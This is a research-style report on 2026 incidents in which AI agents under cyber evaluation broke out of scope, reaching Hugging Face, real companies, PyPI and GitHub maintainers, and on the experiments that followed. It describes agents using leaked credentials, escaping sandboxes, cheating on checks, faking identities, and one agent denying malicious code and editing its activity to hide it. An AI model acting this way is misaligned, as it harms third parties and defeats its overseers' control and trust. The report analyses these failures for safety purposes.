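Even when the owner gives an agent a working credential, the agent may not have permission to do everything the credential makes possible. In the spring, OpenAI gave its agents a shared login for the software service so that they could install packages. The agents used it to build an earlier message board, without exploiting any flaw. They had permission to use the service, but not for that purpose.

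One agent came close to doing what human researchers are expected to do under disclosure policies. When it found exposed secrets, it described them as evidence of a serious security breach and wondered whether it could notify someone. It noted that there was no user to tell and concluded, "Avoid use secrets."

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to how it trained the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Some training tasks were broken because a tool failed or a file was out of reach. An agent that probed its surroundings sometimes found a way to finish anyway. If this earned a good score, training made such probing more likely.

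In one such task, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site so that it showed a particular time, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored the machine, discovered that its browser had far more privileges than it needed, took full control and changed the time. The training process rewarded it. Another agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it exactly, and the training process rewarded that agent too.

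OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from a training run that contributed to the research model and found that out-of-bounds probing had increased as the run went on. Agents had also begun to share information they were not supposed to share, using improvised channels. OpenAI concedes that the line between acceptable and out-of-bounds behaviour is hard to draw in training, because developers often want a capable agent to find shortcuts.

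The impossible tasks in ExploitGym recreated these conditions. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the benchmark, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board. The agents had been trained not to give up, and those that could not finish a task legitimately had plenty of time to look for another way.

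This explanation fits the evidence, but it comes from the company whose training is in question. Wijk and colleagues did not verify OpenAI's report, and their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. A rise in probing during training does not by itself show that training caused the break-in, and OpenAI reports no comparison with a similar model that never earned those rewards. Training also did not make the break-in inevitable, since OpenAI found in later tests that its production prompts made such intrusions much rarer.

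OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier, caused by an unlikely combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination may have been unusual, but its parts had appeared before. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May and had taken over the software service in June.

### Whether contest norms played a part

Two incidents in May also count against the idea that the agents had absorbed a hacker's view of fair play. On 8 May, an agent in training that had to complete a spreadsheet, but could not open the files it depended on, tried to break through the software service to reach the internet. Five days later, an agent looking for a missing protein database used someone's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for the file. Neither task was a security contest, but the agents did on a small scale what others did in July.

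ExploitGym's form probably mattered in more practical ways, none of which required an agent to believe that contest norms gave it permission. Its tasks concern real software, so agents naturally thought of downloading other versions or looking up published attacks. Wijk and colleagues think this led them to the software service, where they found the message board. The test also gave agents a reason to study attacks, and it ran without filters that would probably have blocked many of their actions.

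Calling a method "unintended" may not be an admission of guilt, because in a CTF the word can be a compliment. An agent that found a second flaw in its target might use it to describe clever play. But the agent that wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and those that asked whether the attack was ethical, were writing about permission and harm. The reasons they gave for carrying on were that the task was impossible, that other agents were already involved, or that they might learn something useful.

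CTF norms played no visible part in the decision to attack Hugging Face in the published evidence, since none of the reasoning quoted in either report appeals to the customs of CTF players. The agents paid close attention to the benchmark's rules, but mainly to work out what would get them disqualified. The investigators list twelve kinds of behaviour that they searched for across all the transcripts, and appeals to contest custom are not among them, so a few agents may have reasoned that way unnoticed.

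The agents were more willing to follow rules they made themselves. On the message board they claimed tasks, asked one another to hold off and issued vetoes, which they often respected. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service noted that no one on the board had put a hold on them or forbidden their use outside Hugging Face. It concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions, and OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in some settings. But the other agents had no more right than the one with the credentials to authorise access to a stranger's systems.

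## Other incidents: unclear limits and real targets taken for part of the exercise

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face despite clear instructions, and some wrote that they were exceeding those instructions. In most other well-documented incidents, the testers gave the agents incomplete or false information about what they could reach, and several agents mistook a stranger's system for part of the exercise. The CTF defence fits these cases better, because the agents had some reason to think they were still in the exercise.

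### A broken challenge in 2024

In 2024, OpenAI gave o1-preview, one of its first reasoning models, a broken CTF challenge. The model scanned the network for a fault, ZME Science recounts, and found a management interface that OpenAI had exposed by mistake on the machine hosting the test. Through that interface, the model could see all the running containers, including the broken one. When it failed to diagnose the problem, it started a modified copy of the challenge that revealed the flag at once, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons*.

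The interface was part of the contest infrastructure, which most organisers put off limits, but the model had no working target to attack. It took the flag from the challenge OpenAI had given it and affected nobody outside the company, so it is easy to see the episode as a clever solution. System administrators routinely restart broken containers, and OpenAI described the behaviour as harmless and within what it expected of a model doing that kind of troubleshooting.

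OpenAI also saw "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking" in it. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as access and resources. OpenAI owned the host, so it was entitled to overlook the breach, much as organisers once rewarded teams for hacking the scoreboard. But it added safeguards, and it overlooked the breach only afterwards, so the model could not have predicted that response.

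In several of the 2026 incidents, an agent again looked for a way around a broken task, but this time it could reach the open internet.

### Anthropic's three break-ins

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched its own records for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from a test environment. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, Claude broke into a real organisation's systems.

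All six runs were CTF tasks in an environment supplied by Irregular, the firm that also assessed GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic told Claude that the environment was a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The machines were actually online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic ran the models without its usual classifiers, but they had their ordinary safety training.

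The incident with the most serious effects involved Claude Opus 4.7. The invented company it had to attack shared its name with a real website. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online and assumed this was its intended target. Over four runs, it extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In all four, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real but did not stop. In two, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

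Anthropic writes in its general discussion that when a model recognised a real system and kept going, it did so because it assumed this was part of the challenge. But when Anthropic describes the runs individually, it gives that explanation for only two of the four. If the model in the other two carried on without that assumption, it behaved more like the agents at Hugging Face than like a player who had made an honest mistake.

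In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in its simulated environment for employees to install a software package that did not exist. It saw that it might win by publishing a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To open an account there, it needed an email address, and for that it needed a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free email provider that worked.

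The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

Early in the run, Claude wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that the environment was staged. It did not recognise the certificates that authenticated its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the systems' 2026 date as proof of staging. When automated scanners began installing the package, it took them for scripted actors. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised from the effort involved that the registry was real. Anthropic also says the behaviour fell short of what it wants from Claude, whatever the model believed.

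The third incident involved the newest of the three models, an internal research model. It could not reach its target either, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application, assuming that everything it found was simulated. Later it noticed that the machine was in a cloud account with no connection to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped without anyone telling it to.

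Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault lay in the test set-up and not in what the models were trying to do. It argues that Claude was acting in line with its task, because a CTF task is by design an instruction to attack an external system. This argument is persuasive where a model believed that everything around it was simulated, but much less so for Opus 4.7 after it had worked out that the company was real. Anthropic is also somewhat encouraged that the research model decided to stop, but acknowledges that three incidents with different tasks are not a controlled comparison of older and newer models.

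### Similar mistakes at OpenAI and Meta

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar incident involving its own models in Irregular's tests. The models had instructions to find hidden information in a simulated environment and believed they had no internet access, because the testers had told them so. The environment was again online by mistake, and the fictional target's name again matched a real domain. A model broke into the real website, apparently taking it for the simulated one, then found and used credentials for operating it. Irregular has found no effects beyond the site's own data.

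Irregular told OpenAI that other developers had related incidents in the same testing environment. One badly chosen name may therefore account for more than one of these cases, which makes them weaker evidence of how often models make this mistake than their number suggests.

Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. A model it was developing got onto the internet and hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by US Rep. Lieu's office.

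### Open internet access at the UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had connected its agents to the internet on purpose so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to resemble real ones.

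In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. These rates are a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere, because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort and the runs were not independent. Some agents picked up accounts and instructions that another had left behind.

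In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for terms connected with its task and found an open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The project had nothing to do with the test. The agent proposed a change to it containing malicious code, then invented people to vouch for the change and pressed the project's maintainers to accept it. When another user warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

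A maintainer refused the change. The user who raised the warning had opened the code in an isolated environment. The agent briefly had access to that environment, according to an AISI diagram reproduced on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026). AISI has found no real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone being vigilant.

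It is harder to tell whether the agent thought these people were real. In a passage of reasoning from AISI's technical report, quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), the agent wrote: "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." Yet it appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the scenario. The cover-up doesn't settle the question, because the agent would have hidden its tracks whether it took the developers for characters in an exercise or knew they were real. AISI says its analysis so far gives a mixed picture.

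GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were milder. It used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public, registered accounts with outside internet services, and put a server containing attack code online. OpenAI reports that the server did not work as intended and that there is no evidence anyone's system contacted it.

The account holder may have shared GPT-5.6 Sol's token deliberately, unlike the owners of the credentials in the Hugging Face case, who had probably exposed them by accident. iTnews reports that one Mythos 5 agent published its own GitHub credentials so that other agents could use them, and the token may have been among these. But an account holder can't extend the permission that GitHub gives its users, and GitHub confirmed to AISI that some of the agents' activity had violated its terms of service.

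None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. An agent can evidently respect the barrier around a test, or have no reason to challenge it, and still target people outside.

### Disclosures from September to December

*OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got round the controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. No patient records turned up. People can look up figures on a statistics portal without special permission, but the controls marked where that general permission ended. The agent exceeded it by bypassing them, regardless of what the files contained.

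*How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) groups the Medicare case with others from training or evaluation. In one, an agent accessed a research organisation's non-public data, and in another, an agent altered a third party's database.

On 15 October, India's Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-In, warned that AI agents had exceeded their tasks while developers were using them for research and evaluation. The agents had read business records at real Indian organisations, including personal and confidential material. The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) notes that criminals were separately abusing agentic tools. CERT-In named neither the developers nor the organisations, so its cases may overlap with ones already public.

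None of the Indian organisations had noticed anything. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, an opinion article, points out that the organisations found out only because the developers reviewed their own records and reported what they saw. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected Claude's break-ins either. Owners can't object to an intrusion they don't know about, so a lack of complaints isn't evidence of consent.

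A December case may not belong with the others. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes how Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an agent that was looking for cloud credentials there. Related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies. Whether the case is relevant to scope depends on who ran the agent and why. If a criminal told it to steal credentials, it did what its operator wanted, though the access was just as unauthorised as in the other cases.

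### Instructions and beliefs compared

The table lists the 2026 incidents for which the developers or testers have published details of both the instructions and the outcome. The column on belief is based mainly on the models' written reasoning.

| Agent and test | Instructions on scope | Internet access | Real or simulated? | Did it stop? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic | A simulation without internet; no limits on where to look | Open by mistake | Thought simulated, later recognised as real | No | Credentials taken; access to several hundred rows of production data |
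| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic | The same | Open by mistake | Suspected real, then decided simulated | No | Malicious package ran on 15 systems; a security company's credentials taken and used |
| Research model, Anthropic | The same | Open by mistake | Thought simulated, later recognised as real | Yes, after breaking in | One company's application compromised |
| OpenAI model, Irregular | A simulation without internet | Open by mistake | Apparently thought simulated | No sign that it did | Website compromised; its operating credentials used |
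| Claude Mythos 5, AISI | Three target networks and some exclusions; nothing on how to use the internet | Open on purpose | Mixed: GitHub probably real, developers part of the scenario | No | No lasting harm found; brief access to a stranger's isolated environment |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI | The same | Open on purpose | Not established | No sign that it did | None found |

Each account comes from an organisation whose test went wrong or whose model was involved. Anthropic and AISI have approached METR about an independent review.

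In the reasoning that these organisations quote, no agent claims that CTF players may attack bystanders. Mythos 5 wrote the opposite before it published its package. The agents' mistakes were mostly factual, because they decided that a real company, registry or developer was part of the exercise. The format made this mistake easier, since CTF authors fill their scenarios with convincing companies and staff. Anthropic points out that a realistic target would not by itself have shown a model that it had left the simulation. The contest setting can therefore help explain why an agent missed a boundary, even though CTF norms do not permit crossing it.

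Opus 4.7 reasoned differently in the two runs where it accepted that the company was real but decided that it was part of the exercise. A company can agree to be a target, but Anthropic mentions no sign of such an agreement, and a penetration tester would have had to confirm it before going on.

Mythos 5's handling of the date suggests that these beliefs may have mattered less than they appear to. In Anthropic's test, it treated the year 2026 as proof that its surroundings were fake, and went ahead. In AISI's test, it thought that the year probably was 2026 and that GitHub was real, and it still went ahead. The model may have been better at finding reasons to continue than at working out whether its surroundings were real, though two runs are weak evidence, and in AISI's test it still seems to have thought the developers were part of the scenario.

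Several of these incidents also involved broken tasks. Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's research model both turned to outside systems after failing to reach the targets they had been set up to attack, just as o1 had turned to the host when its challenge failed. A human player whose target doesn't respond can ask the organisers whether the server is down. AISI found that some of its prompts had also been faulty, which led agents to believe, wrongly, that they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. Faulty tasks don't explain every case, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

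### Whether silence can count as permission

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report identified five factors that may have contributed to its agents' behaviour. One was that AISI had not told them what they must not do on the internet. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes two examples from AISI: it had not told the agents to avoid social engineering, which it calls a recognised part of an attacker's craft, or to take care when they might be dealing with real people. AISI thinks clearer instructions might have prevented the incident.

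Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, told Inside AI Policy that the behaviour was "definitely beyond the scope of the assignment" but broke no explicit prohibition. Anyone who treats AISI's silence as permission therefore has to show that the scope was wider than Schneier thinks.

Some evidence supports that argument. AISI asked the agents to imagine they were security experts in a CTF, gave them internet access and removed their filters. According to OpenAI, the prompt also listed several systems as out of scope. A reader could infer that any system not on the list was in scope. An agent with one of the faulty prompts might even have thought that AISI expected it to look elsewhere.

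However, the same prompt named the three networks to attack. When a client gives a tester a list of targets and a list of exclusions, the exclusions normally narrow the list of targets rather than making every other system a target. Players at picoCTF and researchers testing Honeygain's website work under the same principle, that any system not listed as a target is off limits.

Internet access is harder to judge because AISI did allow the agents to use outside systems. It wanted them to download tools, and one of its prompts dealt with installing packages. AISI stated no limits on this permission, but its purpose covered downloading a tool from GitHub, not pressing a GitHub developer to accept malicious code.

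The accounts that GPT-5.6 Sol opened with outside services are an intermediate case. Anyone can open such an account, and a human attacker might well do so. AISI counted this as unsanctioned because it involved real services outside the range and the task did not require it. An agent with only the prompt to go on could have believed in good faith that it was allowed. However, iTnews reports that GPT-5.6 Sol got past four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors, and these were a fair indication that the owners did not want an agent opening accounts.

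However one reads its prompt, AISI could not consent on behalf of GitHub's users, whether by silence or by explicit instruction. GitHub had also stated its own rules in its published terms of service, and the agents broke them.

The missing instructions are more relevant to how well AISI designed the test. AISI says it had not seen the need for them, partly because the developers had trained these models to follow a constitution or a model specification. It assumed that the models, like human testers, would not need to be told that strangers are off limits. Anthropic asks Claude not to harm third parties on a client's behalf, so the assumption had some basis. But AISI relied on it when the models had open internet access, the filters were off and nobody was monitoring the runs live. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising". AISI now plans to monitor its tests live and to require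 a reason each time it gives agents internet access.

Schneier doubts that better prompts can solve the problem in general. He compares the agents to a genie that grants a wish in a way the person never wanted. Inside AI Policy mentions media reports that an agent in Australia, asked to reserve a place in an early-morning gym class, hacked into the gym's system and removed someone else's reservation. Few people would think to forbid that when booking a class. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also warns that an agent with a broad enough goal can exploit ambiguities in the rules.

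An operator can avoid having to foresee every misuse by listing what is allowed and forbidding everything else, but an agent may not follow such a rule. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems were in and out of scope. AISI's prompt named both kinds of system, yet Mythos 5 still targeted outside parties. The tests differed in other ways, since AISI had deliberately opened internet access and had not defined its proper use, so the comparison does not refute Anthropic's view. It suggests, however, that a list of targets may not be enough by itself to keep an agent to those targets.

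## What controlled tests show about agents keeping to scope

In controlled tests, AI agents usually keep to their scope when someone has just told them plainly that a system is off limits. They are much less reliable when that instruction is a few steps old or the task has no legitimate solution. The incidents differed in too many ways to show this clearly, but an experimenter can keep the model and the task the same and change a single sentence.

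### Changing the instructions

To test the effect of wording, Anthropic replayed records of its own runs in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. It cut each record off just before a harmful step, edited the text and let the model continue. When a replay ran for several steps, another Claude model simulated the replies of outside systems, so no real outside system was at risk.

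The work also changed Anthropic's view of the incidents, which it had described in July as closer to operational failures. Anthropic now thinks it relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It concludes that the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that suited the task.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic then replayed the incident with different pieces of text added and counted how often the model still acted against the company.

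| Text added to the record | Only read pages or user data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Text about permission made a large difference, but more proof that the company was real made none, since the model had already accepted that it was. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition. If so, a result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

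Anthropic also paused the replays to ask Opus 4.7 whether it had authorisation, and it answered yes 75% of the time. In one reply it put the probability at 95% and said that taking part in a CTF with a set target was the authorisation. That reasoning is closer to the CTF defence than any quoted from the agents at Hugging Face. But when Anthropic asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The model could evidently apply the right test when prompted, but it questioned its authorisation unprompted in only 1.5% of replays.

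Anthropic tested how long a reminder about scope remains effective with Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package. The reminder included the sentence "Only the hosts, services, and accounts explicitly named in your task are in scope." The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one more step followed the reminder, and in 40% when three steps did. It never stopped without a reminder.

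Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. This effect may help explain why AISI's list of targets, which the agents read at the start of a long run, did not keep Mythos 5 away from GitHub's users. But the replays began when the model was already misbehaving, and it might follow a rule for longer if it read the rule before doing anything wrong.

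### Production prompts and confirmation rules

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises infrastructure outside its target. OpenAI describes the main result in two ways. In one passage, it reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). In another, it reports a possible fall to less than one per cent of the baseline with the prompt and harness of Codex, its coding agent, and calls those experiments preliminary.

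The two figures agree, because one per cent of the baseline is a hundredfold reduction, but they concern different products. Both are relative to the baseline attack rate, not to all runs. If the baseline were 55%, roughly what OpenAI later measured for GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar test, a hundredfold reduction would leave about one attack in 180 runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents when it restarted its cyber tests in July, so at that rate dozens or even hundreds might still have attacked.

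The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harm. But OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the wording.

OpenAI better isolated the effect of an instruction in a set of office tasks involving email, messaging and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. Some runs included a confirmation policy, which tells the model when it must get the user's approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra's overall rate barely changed, from 3.4% to 3.0%. OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so the policy may have added little to what it had already learned.

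### Tasks with no legitimate solution

Several of the incidents followed impossible tasks, which researchers had already begun to use as a test. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered the automatic checks on ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A program that followed the instructions had to fail, so any pass proved that the model had cheated. Leading models often cheated, for instance by editing the checks, though stricter prompts could reduce the cheating considerably. The models did this in files that the researchers had given them, so it was reward hacking but not intrusion into anyone else's system.

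OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second flag outside the assigned target, in the surrounding test infrastructure, where an agent could reach it with a fair amount of work. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on these decoys in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked them, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI had not trained Astra on decoys of this kind, although its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. OpenAI warns that a test with two planted services gives limited evidence about other situations.

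Astra did worse in a test with lower stakes. OpenAI placed models in office tasks just after they had met a barrier such as an "access denied" error, and counted how often they looked for a way round it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. A model that leaves a decoy server alone may still look for a way round a refused permission. When the refusal came from a second model that reviews risky commands and explains why it blocked them, Sol tried to get round it in only 5% of runs and Astra in none. The explanation may have helped, but the tasks also differed between the two tests.

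Anthropic built a CTF scenario in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope, on a simulated internet. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. A second scenario used software and data engineering tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

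| Claude model | Severely harmful act in the CTF scenario | Attempted sandbox escape in ordinary technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The columns measure different acts, so a higher number on the left does not show that the contest made a model behave worse. But the right-hand column shows that models cross boundaries even without a contest. Mythos 5 stands out in the CTF scenario, for which Anthropic reports results from 150 runs. Anthropic cautions that the rates are probably higher than in a fixed test, because an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour.

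Giving an agent a way to quit can do a great deal to keep it in scope. Anthropic's internal research model had begun attacking strangers' systems after the test environment shut down its assigned target. In replays, Anthropic told the model it could end a broken task without losing marks if it gave a valid explanation. When the replay started at the point where the model discovered that the target was gone, it always quit within four steps. It quit within ten steps only 40% of the time when the replay started later, when it was already debating whether the internet around it was real.

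A fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, shows what can happen when an agent has no working way to quit a task. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's set-up. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run, but it also broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information.

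### The simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI tested for a more serious breach of scope, the supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. A Mythos 5 agent had tried this on a real GitHub project during AISI's earlier tests. In a new evaluation, published on 28 September 2026 and run entirely in simulation, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

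This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decoy test, in which Sol attacked in more than half the runs and Astra in none. One possible reason is skill. A supply-chain attack takes many steps, and a more capable model may get further with the attacks it starts, so Astra's higher rate need not mean that it was more willing to try. Another is that the tests tempted the models in different ways. Taking a flag hidden in the test machinery looks like cheating, which OpenAI's training penalises, while sending malicious code to a software project can look like a normal part of an attacker's job, especially to a model told to act as an attacker. Astra may have learned to avoid cheating without learning to avoid attacking outsiders.

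*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, discusses independent tests described in Astra's system card. In these tests, the model created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software. Sometimes it asked for permission, received no human approval and continued anyway. Socket criticises OpenAI for leaving such findings out of its launch announcement. Contest organisers and AI developers both recommend asking when the scope is unclear, but this only works if the agent waits for an answer.

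A single test therefore does not show that a model keeps to its scope. OpenAI reports that Astra still sometimes overreaches in simulated coding work inside the company, for example by using privileged access without clear approval. It attributes this partly to models reading instructions too permissively and assuming that anything not explicitly ruled out is allowed. AISI's agents had made much the same assumption about the internet.

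### Rewarding hacks in training

Training can also change how readily a model crosses a boundary. Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, with an impossible CTF task and a warning that exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count. None of the eight production models it tested, including Mythos 5, attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking attacked in 38% of runs, with a margin of error from roughly 26% to 52%. OpenAI had offered no such comparison when it blamed the July intrusion partly on rewards in training. Anthropic's result makes that explanation more plausible, although it concerns a different company's model and a much easier attack.

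*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), an earlier Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, examined whether the harm comes from cheating itself or from what a model learns cheating means. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in unrelated settings. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and sabotaged code for AI safety research.

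The researchers then repeated the training but told the model in its instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting, for instance because it would help them find faults in their tasks. They call this method inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in nearly all its attempts, but the wider misconduct fell by 75–90%. When they instead told it not to cheat and training rewarded it for cheating anyway, the misconduct spread at least as much as with no instruction about cheating.

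The usual explanation is that a model learns what kind of agent it is from the behaviour that training rewards. Being rewarded for cheating against its instructions teaches it to be an agent that breaks rules, whereas the same act done with permission is only part of the exercise. Anthropic compares the permitted case to the party game Werewolf, in which players lie to their friends without becoming dishonest.

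This seems to support teaching a model that "anything goes" inside a game. A developer that wants an agent to find unintended solutions would do better to permit them openly than to forbid them and then reward them. The study also suggests that a vague or unenforced ban can be worse than open permission. OpenAI's training rewarded agents for taking control of machines they had not been told they could access, which resembles the harmful version of the experiment more than the inoculated one.

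But the researchers gave permission to cheat on tests they owned, and the model never had to work out which systems were in scope. A model that learns "anything goes in a CTF" still has to recognise which systems belong to the CTF, which Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 failed to do. Inoculation might make this mistake more harmful, because the model would act with fewer scruples on any system it mistook for part of the CTF, though the study did not test this. A safer permission would name what it covers, such as the scorer and the test files, and state that it does not extend to other people's systems.

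### Testing the contest framing

None of these experiments changes only the contest framing. Anthropic's CTF experiment changed the evidence of permission, and its sandbox tests removed the contest but also changed the tasks. To test whether CTF norms themselves loosen an agent's conduct, a researcher would have to give the same model the same simulated network and vary only the description of the job.

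A controlled test could present the same task as a CTF with a flag to capture, a penetration test for a client, or an ordinary request to recover a lost file. In each version, the missing string would be the same, and a simulated machine belonging to an uninvolved company would also hold a copy. The researcher would then vary the scope statement. Some agents would receive only a list of targets, some the same list with an explicit ban on everything else, some a sentence allowing "any means" on the listed targets, and some no scope statement at all. Half the tasks would have a legitimate solution and half would not.

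The main result would be how often agents probed the uninvolved company's machine at all, whether or not they got in. Counting attempts would keep differences in skill from distorting the comparison, as they may have done in AISI's simulation. If agents with identical scope statements went out of scope more often in the CTF version than in the penetration test, the framing would be the cause. If they did so equally often, the likelier cause would be the agents' persistence or the scope statement.

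The experiment would need about 290 runs for each framing to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%. That is about 37 runs for each of the eight combinations of scope statement and solvability, or nearly 900 in total for the three framings. Testing whether a particular sentence has a different effect in a contest than in a client's test would take many more.

### Simulated targets and real ones

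A simulation can test how an agent treats systems that appear to belong to someone else, but the agent may notice that they are simulated. In every run of Anthropic's CTF scenario where a model did severe harm, the model had expressed the view that something about its situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. Anthropic admits that a model that reaches this conclusion in a simulation is correct, which makes the harmful act less worrying. The measured rates may therefore overstate how often the models would harm real people.

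They may also be too low, because a model that suspects a test may behave better if it expects someone to check. OpenAI lists awareness of being tested among the limits of its results. Astra is also better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. Researchers will therefore find it harder to tell from its reasoning whether it left a system alone out of respect for the owner or because it recognised the test.

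Replays of the Mythos 5 incident suggest that the model's belief about whether its target was real only partly explains its behaviour. When Anthropic added signs that the model was on the real internet, the share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% at one important point. It went outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when a line stated unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

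Asking a model what it would do cannot replace testing its behaviour. Anthropic asked its research model 300 times whether it would take the next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. The model said no 225 times, but in 210 of those replies it carried on with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. The same model had stopped on its own in the original incident, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

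The incident during AISI's tests with open internet access shows that such conduct also happens outside simulations. It can't show whether agents are more careful with real targets, because the tasks differed from those in the simulations, agents in many of the live runs may never have faced a similar temptation, and Anthropic's auditor was trying to provoke misconduct.

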